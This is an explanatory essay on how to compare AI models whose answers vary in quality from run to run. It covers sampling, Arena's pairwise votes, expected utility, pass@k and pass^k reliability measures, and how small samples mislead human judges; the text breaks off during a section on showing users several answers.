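# Comparing AI systems whose outputs vary in quality: human judgment and the limits of pairwise votes

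## Why one model gives good and bad answers, and how people compare models

Generative AI models produce text, code or images on request. People mostly compare them by giving two models the same request, reading an answer from each and deciding which is better. Developers test new models this way, and public websites turn millions of such choices into rankings. But the same model can answer the same request well once and badly five minutes later, and a person who sees a single answer cannot tell whether it was typical. Comparing models is therefore partly a problem of judging from small samples, which psychologists and statisticians studied in forecasting and in the rating of employees long before language models existed.

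### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

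Temperature sets how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T, then gives the token a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the leading token is called greedy decoding.

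Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the chance of picking it every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Because each token affects the choice of the next, one early departure, such as a different first step in a proof, can change the rest of the answer.

A system's output distribution for a prompt is all the outputs it could give, with their probabilities. The term also applies to a whole set of prompts. Much of the variety is harmless, since two answers can differ in every sentence and be equally good. The variety that matters for a comparison is run-to-run variability, meaning differences in quality between one system's outputs for the same prompt.

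Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. Graphics processors work in parallel and handle requests in batches, which can change the order in which they add numbers, as Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, and two tokens with nearly equal scores can swap places. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about as often for the better as for the worse.

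Greedy decoding can also give a false picture of what users get if the product they use samples. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on 164 coding problems. The model solved 89.6% with greedy decoding and an average of 84.1% when sampled at temperature 1. The best and worst of its 128 sampled runs differed by 11 percentage points.

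### How far scores move between runs

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how reliably language models can operate particle-physics software, ran ten models five times each on the same 28 tasks, with the same prompts and settings. The models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 and varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. But results on individual tasks were less consistent. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 49 (17.5%) passed in some runs and failed in others.

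Both figures can be true because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Forty-nine unstable combinations make about five unstable tasks per model. If each were a coin toss, the number of tasks a model passes would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The measured value was 0.94. So a steady average doesn't show that a model's answers are steady, and someone who gives a model one task gets a single answer, whatever the average.

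How much a model's results vary between runs depends on the model and on how close the tasks are to the limit of its ability. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and sometimes on the other two. *AgentLens* (2026) reports much more variation for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was inconsistent enough to expose variance. Of 32 test points in a coding evaluation, GLM-5.1 passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

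### Prompts, repeated outputs and judges

Run-to-run variability is only one reason why scores differ. A judge is the person who rates or compares outputs, or a "model judge" when a language model does the job. The score that one answer receives depends on the prompt, on which of the possible outputs came up, and on who judged it. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write this as a sum:

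score = the system's mean + prompt effect + output effect + judge effect + remainder

The remainder covers variation that the other terms miss, such as a judge being harsh on one particular question. The estimates of these terms come from five models that each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, ten times. The same models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the variances (average squared distances from the mean) for a small model and a much stronger one.

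| Source of variation | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 1.53 | 0.39 |
| Between repeated outputs | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Between judges | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Remainder | 1.49 | 0.83 |

The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 means only that its repeated answers earned about the same scores, though the texts may well have differed. MT-Bench is also easy for such a model (one of the judges gave it an average of 9.6 out of 10), so bad answers are unlikely to show up. On the harder tasks in *AgentLens*, a capable model was far from consistent.

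Variation between prompts is easy to confuse with variation between outputs for the same prompt. A system that fails 20% of the time may fail one time in five on every prompt, or it may always fail on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. For code, the second pattern seems closer to what happens. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The tests used a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have produced more mixed results.

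The relative effects of prompt wording and repetition also depend on the quality being measured. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, in ten wordings, 100 times per wording. Wording accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repetition for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%.

Judges add variation because each one is somewhat inconsistent and some are stricter than others. Among model judges, differences in strictness are larger than each judge's inconsistency. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from three different model judges were two to four times as far apart as scores from one model judge over ten runs. A fixed panel can be quite consistent. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), drawing new answers from a model produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the old answers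 again. These findings don't carry over directly to human judges, who get tired and disagree about taste.

An AI agent's score can vary widely between identical runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one evaluation of an agent 23 times without changing anything, and the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the model judge varied from run to run, so the agent accounts for only part of the spread.

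### Ratings, votes and leaderboards

Human judges usually either rate each output on a scale, say from 0 to 10, or cast a pairwise vote, choosing the better of two outputs, one from each system. A rating records how good a judge found the output, but each judge decides what a 7 means. A pairwise vote is quick and doesn't require judges to agree on a scale, but it counts a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one.

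The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of pairwise votes that a system wins against another system or a set of systems. A win rate against a mixed set of opponents is hard to interpret, because winning 60% of votes against strong systems is a better result than winning 60% against weak ones.

Public leaderboards have to deal with this, since their models face different opponents. The best known is Arena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which has since become a company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses its rankings. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, reads one response from each of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. Only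 votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each system i gets a single score s_i, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds that one system beats the other:

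logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), so setting the logit of P(i beats j) equal to s_i − s_j gives P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). If system A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then s_A − s_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and s_B − s_C = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The differences add up to ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so the model predicts that A beats C six times for every loss, or in 86% of votes, even if nobody has compared the two.

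Real votes never fit the scores this neatly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Only differences between scores matter, so the person fitting the model must also choose a reference point. Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, which chess federations update after every game so that recent results weigh more. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained that it switched to Bradley–Terry because most language models do not change once released, so the order of the votes should not matter. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

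On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of another Gemini 4 model with 1,520. As in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With a 7-point lead, the first model should beat the second in about 51% of votes. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind the leader, should win about 45% of its votes against it.

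With gaps this small, chance can decide the order, and a model chosen for its top score may well score lower when measured again (regression to the mean). Arena therefore prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places compatible with the confidence intervals around the scores. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) showed that reversing three votes in an older set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model. They deliberately picked the three most influential votes, and random changes barely disturbed the ranking, so the result is better evidence about close races and manipulation than about everyday noise.

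### The erratic system and the steady system

More votes narrow the interval around a Bradley–Terry score, but they don't show whether a system won with answers that were always slightly better or with answers that were usually better but occasionally useless.

Suppose an erratic system and a steady one answer the same prompt repeatedly, and a judge perceives the quality of each output without error. The only variation then comes from differences between a system's own outputs. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the erratic system scores 7 in 80% of its outputs and 0 in the other 20%, where it might cite a nonexistent source or write code that does not run. The steady system always scores 6.

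| | Erratic system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | 7 (80%), 0 (20%) | 6 (100%) |
| Mean | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 0 |

Four times out of five, a judge who sees one output from each system compares a 7 from the erratic system with a 6 from the steady one, and votes for the erratic system. Each of those votes is correct, since the 7 is the better output. But the steady system is better on average, by 0.4 points. Collecting more votes of the same kind will only make the erratic system's lead look more certain.

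## Deciding which outputs count: the average, the worst or the best of several

The erratic system wins more votes, but the steady system has the higher average. Which measure should decide the comparison depends on how people use the outputs. A company that sends every answer straight to its customers will send them the ones that score zero, while a novelist who asks for ten opening lines and keeps one can ignore the failures. For systems that vary, "better" has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies the use.

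### Text generators as lotteries

Economists have the same problem when they compare investments with uncertain returns, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) applies their tools to text generators. Economists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so a system's output distribution for a prompt is a lottery over texts. Prompts vary too, which makes a system in use a lottery over lotteries. We can reduce it to a single lottery by weighting each prompt's output distribution by how often the prompt occurs.

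A utility function gives each text a number for how good it is to a particular person. The expected utility of a system is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each text. Evaluators who rank systems by their average rating therefore treat ratings as utilities and compare expected utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this pattern if they satisfy four axioms. For any systems X, Y and Z:

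- Completeness: the person prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then for some probability p, a mixture that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0. Mixing the same third system into both does not change which one the person prefers.

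Continuity makes it possible to measure utility by finding the probability p at which a judge is indifferent between a certain 6 and a gamble that gives a 7 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. If the scores on the 0–10 scale are true utilities, p is 6/7, or about 86%. The erratic system gives a 7 only 80% of the time, so this judge should choose the steady one. But a judge who can publish a 7 and has little use for a 6 might be indifferent at 60%, and should choose the erratic system. The average scores, 5.6 for the erratic system and 6 for the steady one, are a reliable guide only for judges whose utilities match the scale.

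Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that independence often fails for text generators. Suppose two consumer chatbots, X and Y, never write anything offensive, and a company prefers X. Now replace 1% of each chatbot's answers with answers from a third system that sometimes insults people. Expected utility still favors X, because the insults lower both totals by the same amount. But the company can no longer release either chatbot, so it is now indifferent between them. Making the utility of an insult more negative still leaves X ahead, because the penalty applies equally to both.

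A defender of expected utility could reply that the company is comparing each chatbot with releasing nothing, and would still pick X if it had to release one. I think this reply defends the axiom but not the practice of ranking systems by average rating, which would put X first without showing that neither chatbot is fit for release. A company that accepts no chance of an insult, however small, also violates continuity, because it would prefer a dull, safe chatbot to a brilliant one that insults one user in a million.

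Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend average ratings only when no single output can make a system unusable. They object to pairwise votes for a similar reason. A system can win more than half of the votes and still be the less preferred of the two because it sometimes fails catastrophically.

### Three uses of the same two systems

If people use one output as it comes, the mean is the natural criterion, and the steady system wins by 6 to 5.6.

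Suppose a user requests three outputs and keeps the best, a procedure called best-of-n with n = 3. The probability that all three of the erratic system's outputs are zeros is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of cases the user gets a 7, so the average quality of the chosen output is 6.94. The steady system still gives a 6, however many outputs the user requests. The erratic system is ahead even with two outputs, with an average of 6.72.

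This assumes that the user can tell a 7 from a 0, which is harder if the 0 is a well-written answer with an invented source. With two outputs, the user gets one good and one bad answer 32% of the time. If the user picks the good one with probability q, the average quality is 0.64 × 7 + 0.32 × q × 7, which exceeds 6 when q is above 68%. A user who guesses (q = 50%) gets an average of 5.6, the same as with a single output, but has to read twice as much.

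In the third use, a zero is intolerable. Suppose a firm sends ten answers to a client without checking them and loses the contract if any of them is useless. The erratic system gives ten usable answers with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Even if its 7s became 10s, raising its mean to 8, well above the steady system's, the firm would still lose the contract 89% of the time.

| Use | What counts | Erratic system | Steady system |
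|---|---|---|---|
| One output, unchecked | Mean quality | 5.6 | 6 |
| Three outputs, user keeps the best | Mean quality of the best | 6.94 | 6 |
| Ten outputs, none may be a zero | Chance of no zero | 11% | 100% |

### When one system is better for every use

An evaluator can sometimes choose between two systems without knowing how their outputs will be used. This is possible when one system stochastically dominates the other, which means that its outputs are at least as likely to reach every pass mark and more likely to reach at least one. Neither system in the example dominates. At a pass mark of 6, the steady system always passes and the erratic one passes 80% of the time. At 7, the erratic system still passes 80% of the time, but the steady one never passes. If the erratic system's failures scored 6 instead of 0, it would dominate.

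When one system dominates on a prompt, it ranks at least as high as the other on every criterion so far. Its mean is higher, and for any number of outputs, its best and its worst are on average at least as good as the other system's. Its expected utility is at least as high for everyone who prefers better outputs to worse ones, however bad they consider a zero. It also wins at least half of the pairwise votes, if a tie counts as half a win and judges make no errors.

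A weaker condition, second-order dominance, applies only to people who are averse to risk, meaning that each extra point of quality is worth no more to them than the one before. Such people always prefer a certain 6 to a gamble with an average below 6, so they all choose the steady system for a single unchecked output.

Dominance is harder to establish from sampled outputs than from known probabilities. A system that fails disastrously in 1% of its outputs has a 61% chance of showing no such failure in a sample of 50, so it may seem to dominate a safer system.

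### Success at least once, and success every time

Many tasks have only two outcomes, such as code that either passes its tests or fails. For these, best-of-n becomes the standard measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and worst-of-n becomes pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to get the case right every time. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

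An evaluator who has run a task n times, with c successes, can estimate both by counting the possible sets of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets. One contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 29.2%. The simpler estimate of 0.7³, or 34.3%, is too high on average, because cubing an overestimate of the success rate produces a larger error than cubing an underestimate of the same size.

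The formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged. If an agent refunds an order on its first attempt, the second attempt is a different task unless someone resets the database.

To score a whole test, evaluators compute each measure for every task and then average. Two agents with the same success rate can get very different scores. Suppose both succeed in 70% of runs, but the first has a 70% chance on every task, while the second always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

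| | 70% chance on every task | Always solves the same 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@8 | 1 − 0.3⁸ = 99.99% | 70% |
| Pass^8 | 0.7⁸ = 5.8% | 70% |

These are the two extremes for agents that average 70%, and real agents fall between them. Reducing each agent to a single lottery over all prompts makes the two look identical, because each succeeds with probability 0.7 on a random task. The difference appears only when someone repeats a task. For the same reason, dominance over a whole set of prompts doesn't settle a best-of-n comparison unless it holds on each prompt.

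Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found two models with similar average success rates but very different reliability. They gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts per task and a fresh copy of the database each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 57.4%. But the estimated pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts at a task succeed, was 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra mostly solved the same tasks each time, while Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but few of them every time.

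### How consistent current systems are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

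Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16 over many runs, while an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest would score 1. Inconsistent agents tend to score too high when there are few runs, because the runs can agree by luck. With five runs per task, the first agent's expected score is 0.33.

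Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability, a score that covers outcome consistency along with matters such as sensitivity to rephrased instructions. Outcome consistency remained low across models. On the study's dashboard, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists accuracy of 79.5% and outcome consistency of 0.829, while Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% and 0.795 for an older model. On 26 tasks, the gain in accuracy is equivalent to about five more tasks solved, and the gain in consistency to about one fewer task with mixed results. A difference of one task is weak evidence, so the case for slow progress rests on the pattern across all 15 models.

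An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so high consistency doesn't imply good performance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every time. The tests also used a temperature of zero where possible, so agents may be less consistent in products that use a higher temperature.

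Newer models do much better on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

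| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the last measure, against 96% to 98% on a single try. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly any of this gap is run-to-run variability. Subtracting the third column of figures from the second gives the chance that four answers to the same question are a mix of right and wrong, which is 0.4% for Astra and 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Astra gets nearly the same questions right every time. Its score drops to 92.4% because a family contains four different questions, any of which may be one that it always gets wrong. Averaged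 over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs and half from questions with mixed results.

A model's settings also affect its consistency. With less reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries (pass@4), but the share it answered correctly all four times fell from 97.5% to 90.7%. Someone who looked only at pass@4 would miss this drop.

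These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had gotten wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them the same question four times.

### When variability is an advantage

When a machine can check outputs with little computation, a system that usually fails can be the better choice. In proof search, a model writes candidate proofs and a program such as Lean checks every step. A wrong proof only wastes some computing time, and one correct proof is enough.

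Suppose one system has a 5% chance of proving any given theorem on each attempt, while another always proves the same 30% of theorems and never the others. With one attempt per theorem, the second system proves six times as many on average. After seven attempts per theorem the first has caught up, and after 100 it has proved 99.4% of them, while the second is still at 30%.

The lower the success rate, the easier each output must be to check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and so 1/p times the resources needed to produce and check one output. At a 5% success rate, that means 20 attempts. A program can check 20 proofs in the background, but an expert who needs an hour for each would spend 20 hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accordingly includes failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost of a success.

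The checker also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of the outputs are correct, 84% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem, where only one output in a thousand is correct, that share falls to 9%, and further attempts mostly add wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Business tasks often lack such a checker. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so a user would have seen no obvious sign of failure. A user can therefore achieve Kimi-K3's 93.9% only by recognizing a successful attempt and undoing the others. This is why Rabanser and colleagues ask for more consistency from agents that act alone than from assistants whose suggestions a person reviews.

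In creative work, people may want variety for its own sake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job. Choosing the best of several outputs also gains nothing when a system repeats itself, because ten identical opening lines give a novelist no more choice than one.

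## Choosing how many outputs each judge sees

After deciding which outputs count, an evaluator must choose how many each judge should see. Arena's voters see only one per system, and people don't always notice how little they can learn about a system's variability from a single output.

### What one, three or five outputs reveal

If a system fails in a fraction p of its outputs, a judge who sees n independent outputs sees no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the erratic system, which fails 20% of the time, and to a system with a fault that affects 5% of its outputs. The last column is based on a judge who scores every output correctly, averages the scores and picks the system with the higher average. In the long run, the steady system has the higher average.

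| Outputs from each system | Erratic system shows no failure | 5% fault stays hidden | Judge picks the steady system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 79% |

Most of the improvement comes early. The share of judges who pick the worse system falls from four in five when they see one output from each system to one in three when they see five. Accuracy dips at ten outputs because of the particular scores in this example. One failure in five outputs lowers the erratic system's average to 5.6, below the steady system's 6, but one failure in ten lowers it only to 6.3.

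Five outputs are far too few to reliably find a fault that appears in 5% of them. An evaluator needs 59 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and few judges will read 59 answers from each of two systems. Five good outputs are also weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a system that fails 45% of the time will still produce no failures in about one in 20 samples of that size.

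These figures assume that failures occur at random. If a system instead always fails on the same fifth of prompts, five outputs for one prompt show no more about how often it fails than one output does. One output for each of five prompts shows much more, because the chance of seeing no failure falls from 80% to 33%. But the judge then can't tell whether a failure would recur if the system tried the same prompt again. For an overall comparison, different prompts usually make better use of a judge's time, especially for code, where Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly pass or fail a given problem consistently. Repeated outputs for the same prompt are necessary when the question is whether a system can do the same job reliably.

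### The experiment with scrambled prompts

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the image generator DALL-E to test how the number of examples affects judges' certainty. They took 15 prompts from the DALL-E website and made a scrambled copy of each by shuffling its words, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". DALL-E produced four images for each prompt, original or scrambled. They treated the original and scrambled prompts as two systems and could predict which was better, because images from scrambled prompts should match the original request less well.

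Each judge compared the systems four times, seeing images for one, two, four and eight prompts. For every prompt, the judge saw one randomly chosen image from each system. The systems were labelled A to H, as if there were eight of them, so that judges would not carry over what they had learned from an earlier comparison. Judges considered how interesting, coherent and relevant to the prompt the images were, then gave the percentage chance that one system was better than the other.

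Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 29. They dropped people who were not native English speakers or who took part more than once. They also dropped anyone who contradicted themselves, for example by giving A a 70% chance of being better than B and B a 60% chance of being better than A. (They allowed the two figures to add up to as much as 110%.)

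The remaining judges favored the normal prompts at every sample size. From two examples per system upward, their certainty grew as they saw more, though it grew less between four and eight examples than between two and four. Judges who saw only one example per system were surprisingly certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky believe that these judges failed to imagine how much the quality of a single system's images could vary, which became visible only with two or more examples.

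That explanation is plausible, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did not test it separately. The judges also favored the system that was in fact better, so the experiment can't show that certainty after one example leads people to wrong conclusions. The pattern looks odd because a judge who uses evidence well should, on average, be less sure after one pair of images than after two. With 29 judges, chance could account for some of this, and so could the order of the comparisons, which the researchers do not mention shuffling. A cleaner test would present two sets of images from the same system as if they came from different ones. Any certainty would then be misplaced, and the experimenter could see whether it fell once judges had seen how much the images varied.

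The design also mixes variation across prompts with variation across a system's outputs for a single prompt. Each additional example came from a new prompt, so judges never saw two images that one system had made for the same prompt.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four examples per system. I would treat four as a minimum because their two systems differed by design, whereas competing products are often much closer in quality.

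### Why small samples convince people

People can put too much faith in small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at two meetings of psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had produced a statistically significant result, with a z-score of 2.23 (the effect is 2.23 standard errors from zero). They asked how likely it was that another 10 subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

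The correct answer is a little under half. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, the expected z-score for half as many subjects is 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just short of the 1.645 needed for significance. The respondents greatly overestimated how often the smaller sample would reproduce the larger one's result. A judge who sees one good output and expects the next to be equally good makes a similar mistake.

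People can judge some small samples fairly accurately. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accurate predictions about coin flips. On average, participants put the chance of heads after nine heads in a row at 32% to 37%, as if they expected tails to balance the streak. But when they estimated how often ten flips would give each possible number of heads, their answers were fairly accurate, once the researchers allowed for the large effect of the answer categories. In the first experiment, participants put the probability of exactly five heads, which is actually 25%, at 20% when they had eleven categories to fill in and at 39% when they had two.

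When asked, people can have a reasonable idea of how the results of ten fair coin flips will vary. A judge of AI outputs doesn't know the odds, and usually nobody asks about the variation. This fits Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's suggestion that judges fail to think of the variation.

#### Rare failures that judges never see

The closest laboratory equivalent to comparing two unfamiliar systems is an experiment that Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In it, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for money. The table shows three of the six problems,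 each a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, in points.

| Gamble (otherwise 0) | Certain outcome | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance to lose 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |

The first gamble looks almost exactly like the erratic system, with a good result 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. But its average is 3.2, so the students who chose it after sampling picked the option with the higher average. The second gamble is the better warning for evaluators. Its bad outcome is rare, and it loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss of 3, yet twice as many students chose it after sampling as after reading the odds. In the third problem, the rare outcome is a large win, and sampling made the gamble less popular.

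In all three cases, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, in large part because they had seen too little of it. The median student drew 15 outcomes, about seven from each gamble, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In the third problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. This affected their choices. Across the problems with a rare bad outcome, students picked the option containing it 92% of the time if it had come up less often than expected, and 50% of the time otherwise.

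Small samples underrepresent rare events more often than they overrepresent them. Judges who each see five outputs from the erratic system will see one failure on average, but about 33% of them will see none, 41% will see exactly one and 26% will see more. The average over all judges is correct, but more of them underestimate the failure rate than overestimate it. This matters in a vote, which counts how many judges prefer each system and doesn't average their estimates.

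Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, accept that people may be weighing rare events normally and working from the frequencies in their own samples. If so, telling judges to take failures seriously will not help those who have seen none. They need to see more outputs or be told the failure rate.

#### Differences that look larger than they are

Small samples also exaggerate the gap between two options, which Hertwig and Pleskac call the amplification effect. The true gap between the erratic and steady systems is 0.4 points. With one output from each, a judge sees the erratic system ahead by 1 point 80% of the time and behind by 6 points 20% of the time. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points, five times the true value. It falls to 1.4 points with three outputs from each system and 1.1 with five.

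On average, the apparent gap is at least as large as the true one, counting its size regardless of which system it favors. Random errors can push the observed difference either way, and when they push it past zero, the judge sees a gap in favor of the wrong system instead of a small gap in favor of the right one.

Hertwig and Pleskac measured the effect in 1,000 pairs of randomly generated gambles, with prizes between 0 and 100. The gambles' true averages differed by 15.2 on average. With two draws from each gamble, the expected gap between the sample averages was 23.1, about 1.5 times the true gap, and with ten draws it was 17.2, or 1.1 times. They calculated that someone who always chose the gamble with the higher sample average would pick the better one about 60% of the time with one draw from each, 78% with five and 81% with seven. Increasing the sample from 10 to 20 draws added only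 two percentage points.

These results are a reasonable argument for showing each judge about five outputs, since judges learn the most from the first few. But the gambles differed more than competing systems often do, and the accuracy figures average over all kinds of gambles. When a rare failure decides which system is better, as in the running example, judges who see five outputs are right less than 78% of the time.

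Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop sampling so soon partly because of amplification. A small sample can make the gap between two options look larger than it is, and a large gap makes the choice feel easy. Judges who can request more outputs may therefore stop when chance has made one system look much better. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of outputs in advance.

### What happens when users see several answers

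Chatbots normally show one answer at a time, but several researchers have tried showing more. Most of these studies measure whether users trust an answer or find its errors, rather than which of two systems they prefer, so they are only indirectly relevant to evaluation.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. Each participant saw, in varying order, a single answer, a list of ten, and another list of ten with similar passages highlighted. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these.

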